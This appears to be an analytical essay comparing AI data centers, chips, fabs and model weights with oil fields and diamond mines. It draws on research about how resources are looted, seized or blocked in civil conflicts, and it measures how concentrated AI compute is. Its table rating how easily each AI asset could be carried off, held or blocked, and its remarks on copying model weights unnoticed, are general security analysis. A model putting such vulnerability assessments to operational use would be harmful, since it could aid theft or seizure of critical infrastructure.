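# Can Data Centers, Chip Fabs and Model Weights Be Captured Like Oil Fields and Diamond Mines?

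## What makes a resource easy to capture

Different natural resources attract different kinds of conflict. Oil fields have drawn coups, government seizures and wars of secession. River diamonds have paid for rebel armies, and disputes over cropland have fed peasant risings. Since the 1990s, political scientists and geographers have tried to explain these differences by how concentrated a resource is, how easily someone can carry it off, and how easily someone can stop it on its way to market. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now own assets of comparable value. These include data centers that draw as much electricity as a city, the chips inside them, the factories that make those chips, and the files of learned numbers, called model weights, that make up a trained AI model. Whether these assets will also draw coups, seizures and rebellions depends largely on how much of an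 asset's value passes to whoever takes it (the captured value) and how much the owner loses without the taker gaining it.

### Concentration and distance

In *The Geography of “Resource Wars”* (2005), the geographer Philippe Le Billon sorts resources by how concentrated they are and how far they lie from the center of power. A point-source resource, such as an oil field or a deep mine, sits in a small area that one group can control, and exploiting it usually takes a lot of capital and few workers. A diffuse resource, such as cropland, timber or the alluvial diamonds found in riverbeds, is spread over too wide an area for one group to control easily. Le Billon measures distance politically as well as geographically, so a resource counts as distant if it lies along a porous border or among a people whom the regime shuts out of politics. He links each of the four combinations to a different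 kind of conflict.

| | Point-source | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Near the center of power | Coups and fights for the state: Congo-Brazzaville (oil), Yemen (oil) | Rioting and mass rebellion: El Salvador (coffee), Chiapas in Mexico (cropland) |
| Far from the center of power | Secession: Biafra in Nigeria (oil), Bougainville in Papua New Guinea (copper) | Warlordism: Sierra Leone (diamonds), Cambodia (gems, timber) |

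Rebels cannot run an oil industry from the bush, because it needs investors, heavy equipment and buyers, and the companies that supply these will deal only with a recognized government. An opposition that wants the oil money therefore has to become a government, either by seizing the capital or by founding a new state around the oil. By contrast, an armed group can live off diffuse resources far from the capital, such as timber or diamonds, without winning the war. When Charles Taylor made his bid for power in Liberia in 1989, he aimed to take the capital, Monrovia. International troops kept him out of the presidential palace, so he fell back on ruling the hinterland, which had timber, rubber and a port. Farming needs many willing workers, so an army that lives off farmers has to look after them to some degree. The FARC guerrillas in Colombia, for example, guaranteed peasants minimum prices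 for coca and food crops.

Congo-Brazzaville fits the coup prediction best, but it also shows the limits of the scheme. Offshore oil made up 85% of the country's export earnings, and rival politicians fought for it in the streets of the capital in 1993–94 and again in 1997. By Le Billon's logic, the sitting president, Pascal Lissouba, should have won quickly in 1997 because he controlled the state and therefore the oil revenue. Instead, the war lasted five months and ended with his rival Denis Sassou Nguesso in power, after Angola sent troops. This seems to be partly because Lissouba never had the oil money to himself, since the French company that dominated the sector allegedly favored Nguesso.

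Le Billon warns against reading the table as a law. Resources provide a setting for conflict, but history and institutions also do much to shape it. The categories are also loose. The cell for coups includes Iraq's ambitions in Kuwait, which led to an invasion, and Colombia, where guerrillas extorted money from pipeline operators.

### Looting, blocking and the arithmetic of capture

The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Oil, Drugs, and Diamonds* (2003), focused more on what people can do with a resource than on where it lies. He defined lootability as how easily individuals or small teams of unskilled workers can extract a resource and carry it away. Drugs, river gemstones, timber and farm produce are lootable, while oil, natural gas and minerals from deep shafts are not. His other physical measure, obstructability, is how easily a few lightly armed people can block a resource on its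 way to market. Gems and drugs are hard to block because they leave by air in small packages. Logs and ores are easier to block because they travel by truck or train, and oil in a long pipeline above ground is the easiest.

Ross's remaining measure is legality, meaning whether traders can lawfully sell the resource on international markets. Le Billon (2009) explains in *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives* that illegality favors rebels, because a government that traffics in an illegal good risks its standing abroad and rebels have less standing to lose. Governments have the advantage when the good is legal, since buyers should pay a recognized authority more than an armed group.

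Ross derived seven hypotheses from these measures. Four of them matter for AI assets:

- Lootable resources tend to help rebels, and unlootable ones tend to help governments.
- Unlootable resources are more likely to feed separatist wars, since a region has to become a state before it can profit from them.
- An obstructable resource gives a weak armed group leverage even when the group cannot loot it.
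- Illegal resources favor rebels, unless the government is willing to put up with sanctions.

Looting is linked to rebellion because capturing a lootable resource improves the rebels' position relative to the government twice as much as capturing an unlootable one that earned the same. Suppose rebels overrun a resource that earns the government 100 a year. If it is unlootable, like an oil field, the government loses 100 and the rebels gain nothing, so the gap between the two sides moves by 100 in the rebels' favor. If it is lootable, like a diamond field, the rebels also gain 100, and the gap moves by 200.

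Most real cases fall in between, and the same calculation applies. If *V* is the resource's yearly value and *s* is the share of it that the captor collects, the gap moves by *V*(1 + *s*). For example, if *V* is 100 and rebels can sell diamonds only at a 40% discount, *s* is 0.6 and the gap moves by 160. A ransom works differently, because the resource keeps flowing and only the payment changes hands.

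| What happens to a resource worth 100 a year | Owner | Captor | Movement in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels overrun it and cannot sell the output | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rebels overrun it and sell everything at full price | −100 | +100 | 200 |
| Rebels overrun it and sell at a 40% discount | −100 | +60 | 160 |
| Rebels threaten to block it, and the owner pays 30 | −30 | +30 | 60 |

In the last row, a ransom of 30 moves the gap by 60, less than the 100 the rebels would get by shutting the resource down. A group that cares only about weakening its enemy should therefore refuse any ransom below 50, while one that needs cash should take almost any amount. So the same vulnerable pipeline can attract both bombers who want to close it and racketeers who want to keep it running.

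The conflict on the island of Bougainville shows how much damage people can do by denying a resource to its owner without capturing it. Over twenty years, the island's Panguna mine had provided nearly half of Papua New Guinea's export earnings from copper and gold. In the late 1980s a local landowner, Francis Ona, walked out of a meeting at which consultants had rejected his community's claims over chemical pollution. As Le Billon recounts, Ona and other landowners then blew up several of the mine's power poles with explosives stolen from the mining company, and demanded $11 billion in compensation, closure of the mine, and secession. The mine soon shut. The government responded with repression and a blockade, and possibly more than 10,000 people died in the war that followed. The landowners captured almost no copper, so in Ross's terms the mine's value to the captor stayed near zero while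 its value to the owner collapsed.

This arithmetic ignores the cost of holding the ground and running the mine, and the value of zero it gives an unlootable resource is sometimes too low. Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, notes that some military leaders have sold rights to exploit territory that they only hoped to capture. Rebels can thus raise cash from even an oil field before they hold it, if a buyer expects them to win and other governments to recognize them afterwards.

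### Who ends up with the loot

Ross's scheme treats lootability as an advantage for rebels. In *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?*, Snyder (2004) objects that some very durable regimes have had lootable wealth. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled diamond-rich Congo for more than thirty years, and Botswana, Africa's largest diamond exporter, has remained a stable democracy. Snyder attributes the difference in outcomes to what he calls institutions of extraction, the arrangements that determine who gets the income from a resource.

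He distinguishes four extraction arrangements. Under public extraction, rulers take all the income, and under private extraction, miners or traffickers do. Under joint extraction, the two sides share it, through ordinary taxes or a protection racket. Under the fourth arrangement, nobody extracts the resource. Rulers like public extraction best and private extraction least, because private fortunes can pay for private armies, while private actors prefer the reverse. Both sides rank sharing above no extraction. Rulers can seldom monopolize a lootable good, since anyone with a shovel and a sieve can dig for river diamonds. But they can sometimes stop everyone from profiting by spraying the crop or closing the trade routes. If that threat is credible, private actors will share, because some income is better than none. Rulers can also offer them protection from rivals or a legal way to spend the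 proceeds.

In Sierra Leone, such a bargain worked and then failed. Siaka Stevens, who took power in 1968, built his rule on Lebanese diamond dealers. They had buyers and credit abroad but no citizenship, so they could not run for office or easily refuse him. Within five years the share of dealing licenses in Lebanese hands rose from 15% to 78%, and in return the dealers helped to finance the state. Over time they hired their own armed men and needed Stevens less. Stevens, meanwhile, feared a coup and cut recruitment to the regular army until it had 2,000 troops. Joseph Momoh succeeded him in 1985 but did not inherit his network. In 1988 official diamond exports came to $22,000, while the dealers' syndicates were exporting an estimated $250 million a year. Momoh could not pay his soldiers, and when the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front invaded in 1991, the army collapsed and the government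 lost the diamond fields.

In Burma, by contrast, fighting fell sharply as the opium trade grew. Before 1990, some 25 ethnic armies fought the government, many of them funded by opium. The military then offered cease-fires that left the insurgents in charge of the drug trade in their zones, and found ways to take a share of the money. One was an amnesty that let people declare unexplained assets for a flat 25% tax, which raised an estimated $100 million. Opium output more than doubled between 1986 and 1996, and narcotics brought in over half a billion dollars a year, more than the government's official tax revenue.

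Two countries chosen for their contrast cannot prove a general rule, and Snyder does not claim to explain civil war fully. Burma's generals also had a pressing reason to settle, because thousands of student protesters had fled into rebel territory and might have joined the insurgents. Still, the Sierra Leone figures change how one should read Ross's sums. Momoh had lost nearly all of his 100 to businessmen before any rebels crossed the border. How much a captor gains, and from whom, depends partly on bargains made years earlier.

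Snyder also suggests that sharing comes more easily when a resource is concentrated, immobile and easy to detect, as large fixed installations tend to be, because a ruler can then credibly threaten to shut it down. A government can extract money from the people who run such an installation without knowing how to run it.

### Carrying off, holding in place, blocking

A resource can be captured in at least three ways. A thief can carry it off, a government or organized force can take control of it where it stands (its seizability), or someone can block its output without gaining any of it. Le Billon similarly rates how easily rebels can get at a resource through exploitation, theft and extortion. In his ratings, a resource's setting evidently matters at least as much as its value. River gems score high on all three. Onshore oil scores low for exploitation, medium for theft and high for extortion,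 while offshore oil scores low on all three, although it is the same substance and sold for the same price, about 12 cents a kilogram in the 1990s. Diamonds in volcanic pipes, worth up to $500,000 a kilogram, score low for exploitation and only medium for theft and extortion.

Writers on resource conflict often conflate these properties. Wiens (2013), for instance, treats "point-source" as equivalent to "nonlootable" and "diffuse" as equivalent to "lootable", citing earlier work on both pairs. This does little harm for natural resources, because most of the concentrated ones happen to be deep underground or need heavy equipment. But a point-source resource can also be highly lootable, as a warehouse full of cut diamonds would be, and several AI assets look more like that warehouse than like an oil field.

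An occupier can also hold an oil field without profiting from it. Captors of oil and minerals have usually managed to profit because the deposit cannot move. Le Billon observes that extractive companies caught up in a war generally try to keep their access by paying whoever is in power, from a few dollars at a checkpoint to multimillion-dollar concessions. Manufacturers can leave instead of paying.

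### The AI assets

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that AI computing resembles oil. Its paper *Compute is a Strategic Resource* (2025) describes compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, as scarce, concentrated, controllable and highly useful both economically and militarily. Its evidence that compute is controllable is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 and current export controls on AI chips and the tools that make them. These examples show that a supplier can withhold compute, but not whether someone who seized a data center by force would gain much.

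Others use the comparison to make points that aren't about capture. The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) concedes that "data centers are not oil wells"; its concern is that rulers living off AI wealth would have little need of their citizens. More relevant here, the forum essay *Compute Curse* points out that countries discover oil but choose to build compute. A builder can consider the risk of coups and confiscation when choosing a site, while an oil company has to go where the oil is.

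**AI chips** are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Makers increasingly sell them by the rack. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72*, now moving into full production, connects 72 of the company's main processors in one cabinet. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* (2026) that each rack costs about $7.8 million. If a rack weighs two tonnes, that is nearly $4,000 a kilogram, compared with $2 for copper in Le Billon's table of 1990s prices. By value for weight, chips belong with gems rather than metals, although unlike gems they need cooling.

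**Data centers** house the chips and supply them with power, cooling and network links. The research group Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and run specialized AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the largest it tracked in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A campus of this size depends on its power supply at least as heavily as the Panguna mine, which stopped when its power poles fell.

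**Model weights** are the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence" of an AI, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of his time. Weights fit Ross's definition of lootability badly because, although they weigh nothing, unskilled workers could not get at them. They also fit his arithmetic badly, since he was writing about goods that only one party can hold. As SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, an intruder can copy the weights without changing the original, and the owner may never notice. Suppose the copy is worth 100 to the thief and the owner's sales do not suffer. The gap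 between them moves by 100, as it does when rebels wreck an oil field, but here the change comes entirely from the thief's gain rather than the owner's loss. A single figure for the gap hides that difference, so the captor's gain and the owner's loss need separate columns.

**Fabs** are factories that make chips by building up circuits on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 90% of the most advanced logic chips, IAPS reports, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A captured fab would therefore still need a foreign supplier.

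The ratings below compare these assets with two natural resources. They are first guesses based on each asset's physical properties, and records of actual thefts, seizures and attacks could prove any of them wrong.

| Asset | Carrying off | Holding in place | Blocking | Value likely to reach the captor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River diamonds | Easy | Hard, with so much ground to guard | Hard | Most of it |
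| Onshore oil | Hard | Easy for a government, hard for rebels | Easy | Most for a recognized government, little for rebels |
| AI chips | Fairly easy in shipment, harder once installed | Easy for whoever holds the building | Fairly easy | Much of it, if a buyer can power and cool them |
| Data center campus | Hard, apart from the chips | Easy for a government | Easy | Uncertain without the operators |
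| Model weights | Easy for a skilled intruder, hard for anyone else | Hard, since other copies may exist | Hard | Potentially large, for a thief with enough chips |
| Fab | Hard | Easy for an army | Easy | Probably little without suppliers and engineers |

The right-hand column is the least secure because so much of it depends on know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the methods behind AI systems, unlike the weights, are generally not stored in a single file. They are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and the memories of staff, and some could be explained in a brief conversation. This makes them the most diffuse asset an AI company has. Soldiers cannot seize them by controlling the entrance to a data center, but an engineer who changes employers may take some of them along without taking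 any documents.

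## What the evidence shows about resources and conflict

Diamonds offer a fairly clean test of whether lootability matters because they are mined in two ways. Small teams can dig secondary diamonds from rivers by hand, while large companies and governments mine primary diamonds from deep shafts. If lootable goods help rebels, secondary diamonds should be associated with more civil war, but primary diamonds should not.

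*A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore, 2005) tested this with a new database of diamond deposits and production, and found roughly that pattern. Secondary diamonds raised the risk that an ethnic war would break out, though not other kinds of war, and primary diamonds lowered it. The effect was much stronger after the Cold War. This makes sense if rebels turned to diamonds when their foreign sponsors stopped paying, as happened in Angola. According to Ross's *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (2006), gems, timber, drugs and similar contraband helped fund seven of the 92 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1988, and eight of the 36 that began later.

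Ross's own test of diamonds gave nearly the opposite result. He used the value of each country's diamond output per person, whereas Lujala and her colleagues had recorded only whether a country produced diamonds. Primary diamonds were associated with the outbreak of war on eight of his nine measures of civil war. Secondary diamonds were associated with it only on the ninth, which covered separatist wars, and none of the separatist regions had any diamonds. Ross lists his own 2003 paper among the works that this result contradicts.

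But the result is weak evidence about deep mines. Only seven of the 90 civil wars from 1960 to 1999 began in countries with primary diamonds and significant diamond output. Four were in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the other three were in Russia and South Africa. All three countries also produced secondary diamonds, and Ross counts the whole output of such countries under both types, so Congo's river diamonds count as primary too. Without Congo, the link between primary diamonds and war loses statistical significance. After 1985, secondary diamonds seem to matter more, because of wars in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Angola and the Central African Republic, which produced only secondary diamonds.

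### Measuring wealth without measuring war

The first statistical studies of civil war grouped all resources together and reached conflicting results. *Natural resources and civil conflict* (Rigterink 2010) compares two of these studies, which used similar models. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that resource exports greatly raised the risk of war, up to the point where the government became too rich to challenge. James Fearon and David Laitin found no effect for resources in general and a weak one for oil.

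Part of the trouble was the usual measure of resource wealth, resource exports divided by gross domestic product (GDP). War, or the fear of it, can push this ratio up. Suppose a country with a GDP of 1,000 exports oil worth 200, a ratio of 20%. Rumors of war then drive away factories that produced 300, while the oil company stays because it cannot move the field. The ratio rises to 29% even though oil exports have not changed. If war then breaks out, the oil will seem to have caused it. Ross, who had used this measure himself and regretted it, replaced it with rents per person, which is the market value of the fuel minus the cost of extracting it, divided by population.

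With this better measure, onshore fuel was still associated with more civil war. An otherwise average country with no fuel rents faced a 0.92% risk of a civil war starting in a given year, and one with rents of $1,000 a head faced a risk of 1.8%. In these estimates, greater wealth lowered the risk, so oil was dangerous for some reason other than the income it brought. If the oil also raised GDP per head by $1,000, the risk was only 1.32%, and if it raised GDP per head by $2,150, the extra risk disappeared.

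Ross warns against relying heavily on such figures. Only 29 of the 90 wars began in countries with at least $100 per person in fuel rents, and dropping two of them, the wars in Iran in 1978 and 1979, makes the result for onshore fuel statistically insignificant.

He is also cautious about whether loot makes wars longer. Wars in which rebels sold contraband lasted 16.6 years on average, against 7.5 years for the rest. But rebels often fought for years before they sold much of it: four in Afghanistan, ten in Angola and almost 20 in Colombia. A long war gives rebels time to build a smuggling business, so long wars may lead to contraband sales as well as result from them.

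### Oil on land and oil at sea

Oil allows a comparison like the one for diamonds, because rebels can reach a desert well much more easily than an offshore platform. Ross had no figures for how countries with both onshore and offshore oil split their output between the two. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) uses such figures from Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy, and covers 132 countries from 1962 to 2009.

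The researchers multiplied each year's change in the world oil price by a country's average onshore and offshore oil output, each measured relative to GDP. A price rise therefore counts as a large onshore windfall for Iraq, a large offshore windfall for Azerbaijan, and no windfall for a country without oil. They compared each country with itself in other years to remove the influence of lasting features such as terrain or colonial history, and they adjusted for events that hit all countries in the same year. The outcome they studied was escalation, meaning a move from peace to civil conflict (at least 25 battle deaths a year) or from either to civil war (at least 1,000).

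The team found no significant effect of oil windfalls on escalation when it ignored the oil's location. When it separated onshore from offshore oil, the estimated effect was 0.229 for onshore oil and −0.143 for offshore oil, both statistically significant.

| Effect of a rise in the oil price | Iraq (onshore oil worth 45% of GDP) | Azerbaijan (offshore oil worth 40% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of escalation, after a typical rise of about 29% | Up 3 percentage points, or 28% of its average | Down 1.6 points, or 39% of its average |
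| Chance of a new conflict, after a 30% rise | Triples | Falls by 25% |
| Number of active rebel groups, after a typical rise | Up 0.04, or 13% of the average number | Down 0.03, or 10% of the average number |

The tripling is less dramatic than it sounds because it starts from a risk of about 1% a year, the average for the few countries that depend on onshore oil at least as much as Iraq does.

Most large producers have both onshore and offshore oil. The two effects of a windfall cancel when 0.229*ν* − 0.143(1 − *ν*) = 0, where *ν* is the onshore share of output. This gives *ν* = 0.143/0.372, or about 38%. A higher oil price tends to escalate conflict in countries above that share, such as Libya, Sudan and Syria, and to calm it in countries below it, such as Mexico and Cameroon.

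Two wars illustrate the pattern. In the early 1970s, companies found large oil and gas fields in Aceh, in northern Indonesia, and Indonesia's oil output almost doubled, with 80% of it onshore. The Free Aceh Movement tried to extort protection money for a gas plant and launched an offensive in 1976. The rebels grew in number and strength while oil prices soared, and the government defeated them only around 1980, as prices began to fall. Angola's government doubled its offshore output at the end of the 1990s, as prices were rising. It mortgaged future oil revenue to buy weapons and in 1999 attacked the UNITA rebels, who never recovered as a conventional army.

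### When a windfall helps the rebels

Andersen and his colleagues explain these results with a model in which oil money pays for soldiers on both sides. Rebels loot a share *δ* of the onshore oil and none of the offshore oil. If *ν* is the onshore share of oil income, rebels get *δν* of every extra dollar and the government gets 1 − *δν*.

Rebels are usually the smaller force, so a dollar tends to do more for them. Let *γ* be the percentage by which an extra dollar raises the rebels' fighting capacity, divided by the percentage by which it raises the government's. A windfall then shifts the balance toward the rebels if

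*γδν* > 1 − *δν*

Adding *δν* to both sides gives *δν*(1 + *γ*) > 1, so the rebels gain on the government when the onshore share exceeds

*ν* = 1/(*δ*(1 + *γ*))

If rebels loot half the onshore oil (*δ* = 0.5) and a dollar is three times as useful to them as to the government (*γ* = 3), the threshold share of oil on land is 1/(0.5 × 4) = 0.5. In a country with half its oil on land, an extra $100 of oil income gives the rebels $25 and the government $75, which benefits both sides equally because the rebels get three times as much from each dollar. With 70% on land, the rebels get $35 and the government $65, so the extra income favors the rebels.

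| Share of onshore oil looted (*δ*) | Rebels' relative effectiveness (*γ*) | Onshore share above which a windfall helps rebels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100%, so never |
| 0.1 | 3 | 250%, so never |
| 0.05 | 40 | 49% |

The last row matters most for real wars, because rebels seldom steal as much as half of a resource. They can gain from a windfall while looting only 5% of the onshore oil, but only if the same amount of money strengthens them far more than it strengthens the government. This could be true, since a million dollars might double the size of a small guerrilla band but make no visible difference to a national army.

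The formula is more complicated than it looks because *γ* depends on how much money each side already has. If each side's strength were proportional to its oil income, a price rise would increase both by the same percentage, and the balance between them would stay the same whatever the onshore share. For the rebels to gain, their strength has to depend more on oil money than the government's does. This can happen when taxes and foreign loans pay for most of the government's army.

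In the model, a windfall can strengthen the government, but it also makes control of the state more valuable, which gives both sides more reason to fight. The intensity of fighting equals the government's share of total fighting capacity, times the rebels' share, times the government's oil revenue, divided by the cost of troops. If the government has 80% of the capacity and revenue of 100, and the cost of troops is 1, intensity is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16. If a windfall then raises revenue to 120 and the government's share of capacity to 90%, intensity falls to 10.8 because the rebels' chances have become so poor. If the same windfall raises the government's share only to 82%, intensity rises to 17.7, even though the government is stronger than before.

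In a middle range of countries, a windfall should therefore strengthen the government and still bring more fighting. The estimates fit this, since escalation begins at an onshore share of 38%, while the number of rebel groups begins to grow only at 49%. Given the uncertainty in each figure, the gap is too small to confirm it.

The most direct test of the looting explanation uses eight countries with documented oil looting, among them Nigeria, Colombia and Iraq. In years when looting occurred there, an onshore oil windfall increased the number of rebel groups far more than it did elsewhere. Without looting, the effect of onshore oil was too weak to distinguish from zero. But looting isn't a fixed trait of an oil field, and observers can document looting by rebels only where there are rebels, so the way looting is measured partly produces this result.

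The result for offshore oil is more robust than the result for onshore oil. When Andersen and his colleagues excluded members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, the calming effect of offshore oil hardly changed, but the effect of onshore oil shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. When they allowed the effect of oil prices to vary with ethnic divisions, colonial history, geography, population and region together, neither effect on escalation remained significant, though the signs stayed the same. Nordvik had earlier found a similar difference between the effects of onshore and offshore oil on coups.

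### Inside Colombia and across Africa

National averages can hide where the fighting happens, so other researchers have compared places within countries. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas did this for Colombia in 2013. As Andersen and colleagues summarize it, violence rose with the price of oil and fell with the price of coffee. Coffee needs many workers, so a high price raises wages and makes joining an armed group less attractive. Oil employs few people, but a high price brought more revenue to local governments in the oil region, and armed groups preyed on that revenue without having to extract or sell any oil themselves.

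Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa*, divided Africa into squares half a degree wide, about 55 kilometers at the equator, and matched the mining of 14 minerals with records of violence from 1997 to 2010. When the world price of a mineral rose, violence increased around the mines that produced it. By their estimate, the long rise in mineral prices might account for up to a quarter of the average level of violence across African countries in this period. They also found that when an armed group gained control of a mining area, this contributed to local violence spreading more widely, presumably because the group could now afford to fight elsewhere.

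The African data cover industrial mines and leave out small-scale and illegal ones, such as riverbed diggings. Industrial mines are unlootable by Ross's definition, but he notes that rebels who cannot work a deposit themselves can still extort money from the people who do. The African results suggest that armed groups often profit from mines in this or similar ways.

### Studies that find no effect

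Several careful studies have found no clear link between resources and the outbreak of conflict. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui (2013) found no robust effect of oil reserves on civil war once they compared each country with itself over time. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014) found that commodity price shocks did not start new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. However, Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels (2014) found more internal conflict within four to eight years of a giant oil discovery.

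Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) statistically pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* They searched 3,346 studies and kept 46 that used changes in world prices as a natural experiment. They could convert the results of 37 of these to a common scale, which measures how many standard deviations conflict changes when the price rises by one standard deviation.

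| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average effect on conflict | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | <0.001 |
| Minerals dug by hand (artisanal) | 16 | +0.004 | 0.03 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | 0.90 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | 0.001 |
| Mixed bundles | 10 | +0.004 | 0.59 |
| All types, weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 | 0.62 |

The overall average effect is zero because the effects of different types of commodity offset each other. Higher farm prices reduce conflict, while higher prices for oil and hand-dug minerals increase it. Digging minerals by hand employs many people, so higher mineral prices should reduce conflict, as higher coffee prices do. They instead increase it slightly, which suggests that the attraction of loot outweighs the effect of the extra jobs.

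Even effects this small can matter because conflict is rare. In the data that Andersen and his colleagues used, a hundredth of a standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly a twentieth of the average yearly risk of escalation. The farm result is less certain than its p-value suggests. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, the farm estimate fell by more than half and lost statistical significance, while the oil estimate stayed the same. The zero effect for commercial mines is based on four estimates, so it is weak evidence against the results from Africa.

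*A meta-analysis of natural resources and conflict* (O'Brochta, 2019) pooled 69 studies, excluding work on commodity prices, and also found no overall link between resources and conflict. *Natural resources and conflict* (Dasgupta, De Cian and Carraro, 2020) found that both scarcity and abundance were linked to conflict, but that the choice of measures and models greatly affects whether a study finds a link.

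The estimated effect of commodity prices on civil war can depend heavily on how the prices are weighted. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Bazzi and Blattman had weighted each commodity's price by its share in the country's recent exports, so their index could change when exports changed, even if prices didn't. If unrest disrupts the coffee harvest a few years before a war, the weight on coffee falls, and the index mixes the effect of prices with an early effect of the conflict. Using fixed weights, Ciccone found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices cut the risk of a new civil war by about 30%, an effect that was not statistically significant with changing weights.

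This restores the result for farming but not the one for oil. Ciccone combined oil, gas, metals and other minerals into a single index and mostly found no significant effect, and he notes that combining them may be part of the reason. Combining different kinds of oil may also explain Cotet and Tsui's result. If onshore oil raises the risk of conflict and offshore oil lowers it, a study of total oil should find little effect.

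### Whose land the oil lies under

The evidence supports the other half of Le Billon's scheme, distance from the center of power, rather well. Morelli and Rohner (2014), in *Resource Concentration and Civil Wars*, mapped oil and gas fields onto the homelands of 1,120 ethnic groups. They found that a group outside the government was more likely to enter a civil war if its homeland held a large share of the country's oil and gas, especially if its members lived close together. Across 157 countries, civil war was also more likely where oil was spread unevenly among ethnic groups.

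Their explanation is that a government and a minority can threaten each other in different ways. Suppose a minority has a 20% chance of winning a war for the whole country but a 60% chance of breaking away with a region that holds most of the oil. If the government offers it a fifth of the oil money, to match its chance of winning the whole country, secession looks better to the minority. If the government has to offer much more to prevent secession, it may do better by using its army to take everything. Sometimes no division of the money satisfies both sides, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is.

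In *The spoils of nature* (2010), Lujala found that resources affected how long a conflict lasted only if they lay inside the area of fighting. In *Deadly Combat over Natural Resources* (2009), Lujala found that oil and gas production inside the conflict zone was associated with deadlier wars, and production outside it with less deadly ones. No resource had an effect on how deadly a war was when it was measured for the country as a whole. Since the government can spend oil revenue from anywhere in the country, these differences suggest that rebels' access to the resources matters.

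Researchers have tested obstructability much less. Roy (2018), in *Natural Resource Production and the Risk of Conflict Recurrence*, found that lootable resources made a return to war more likely. Unlootable resources seemed to have little effect until she separated those that are easy to block from those that are not. Even then, the effect depended on how the previous war had ended.

The evidence therefore supports ranking assets first by location and by how much of their income an armed group could divert, and only then by value. It gives no reason to apply a figure such as the 38% threshold to computing, because that figure reflects how oil companies, armies and rebels behaved in one set of countries over half a century.

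## How concentrated AI computing is, by place and by owner

The evidence on oil and minerals suggests that location matters more than value, so this section starts with where the compute is. The United States has 5,427 data centers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and most of them do ordinary work such as hosting websites and storing company records. AI computing is much more concentrated. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI sites around the world, which together can draw about 20 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

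### The largest sites and the largest oil fields

Compute estimates usually use H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit calculations a second as NVIDIA's H100 counts as two. By early December 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was the largest site by both power and compute. Its estimated power capacity had risen from 946 to 1,246 megawatts in about a month, which put it ahead of New Carlisle.

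| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

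On 31 March 2026, the ten largest sites in Epoch AI's data held about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million for the same date. The ten largest sites therefore held about 16% of the world's AI compute, and New Carlisle, the largest at the time, held 3.4%. If anything, 16% is too low, because including any big site missing from the data would raise it.

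Measured by concentration, frontier AI computing is a point-source resource to roughly the same degree as oil. The UK Energy Research Centre estimated in 2009 that some 25 fields produced a quarter of the world's crude, so the ten largest must have produced between 10% and 25%. In 2019, Saudi Aramco put the capacity of Ghawar, the largest field, at 3.8 million barrels a day, a little under 4% of world output.

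A data center loses its share of world AI compute much faster than an oil field loses its share of world oil production. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a captor who took New Carlisle in March 2026 and could not add chips would go from 3.4% of world compute to about 1% after a year and 0.3% after two. Compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months, almost exactly the world's pace, so the largest site's share has probably stayed at 3% or 4%. But a different site became the largest six times between June 2025 and May 2026. A captor would need a steady supply of new chips to keep the same share.

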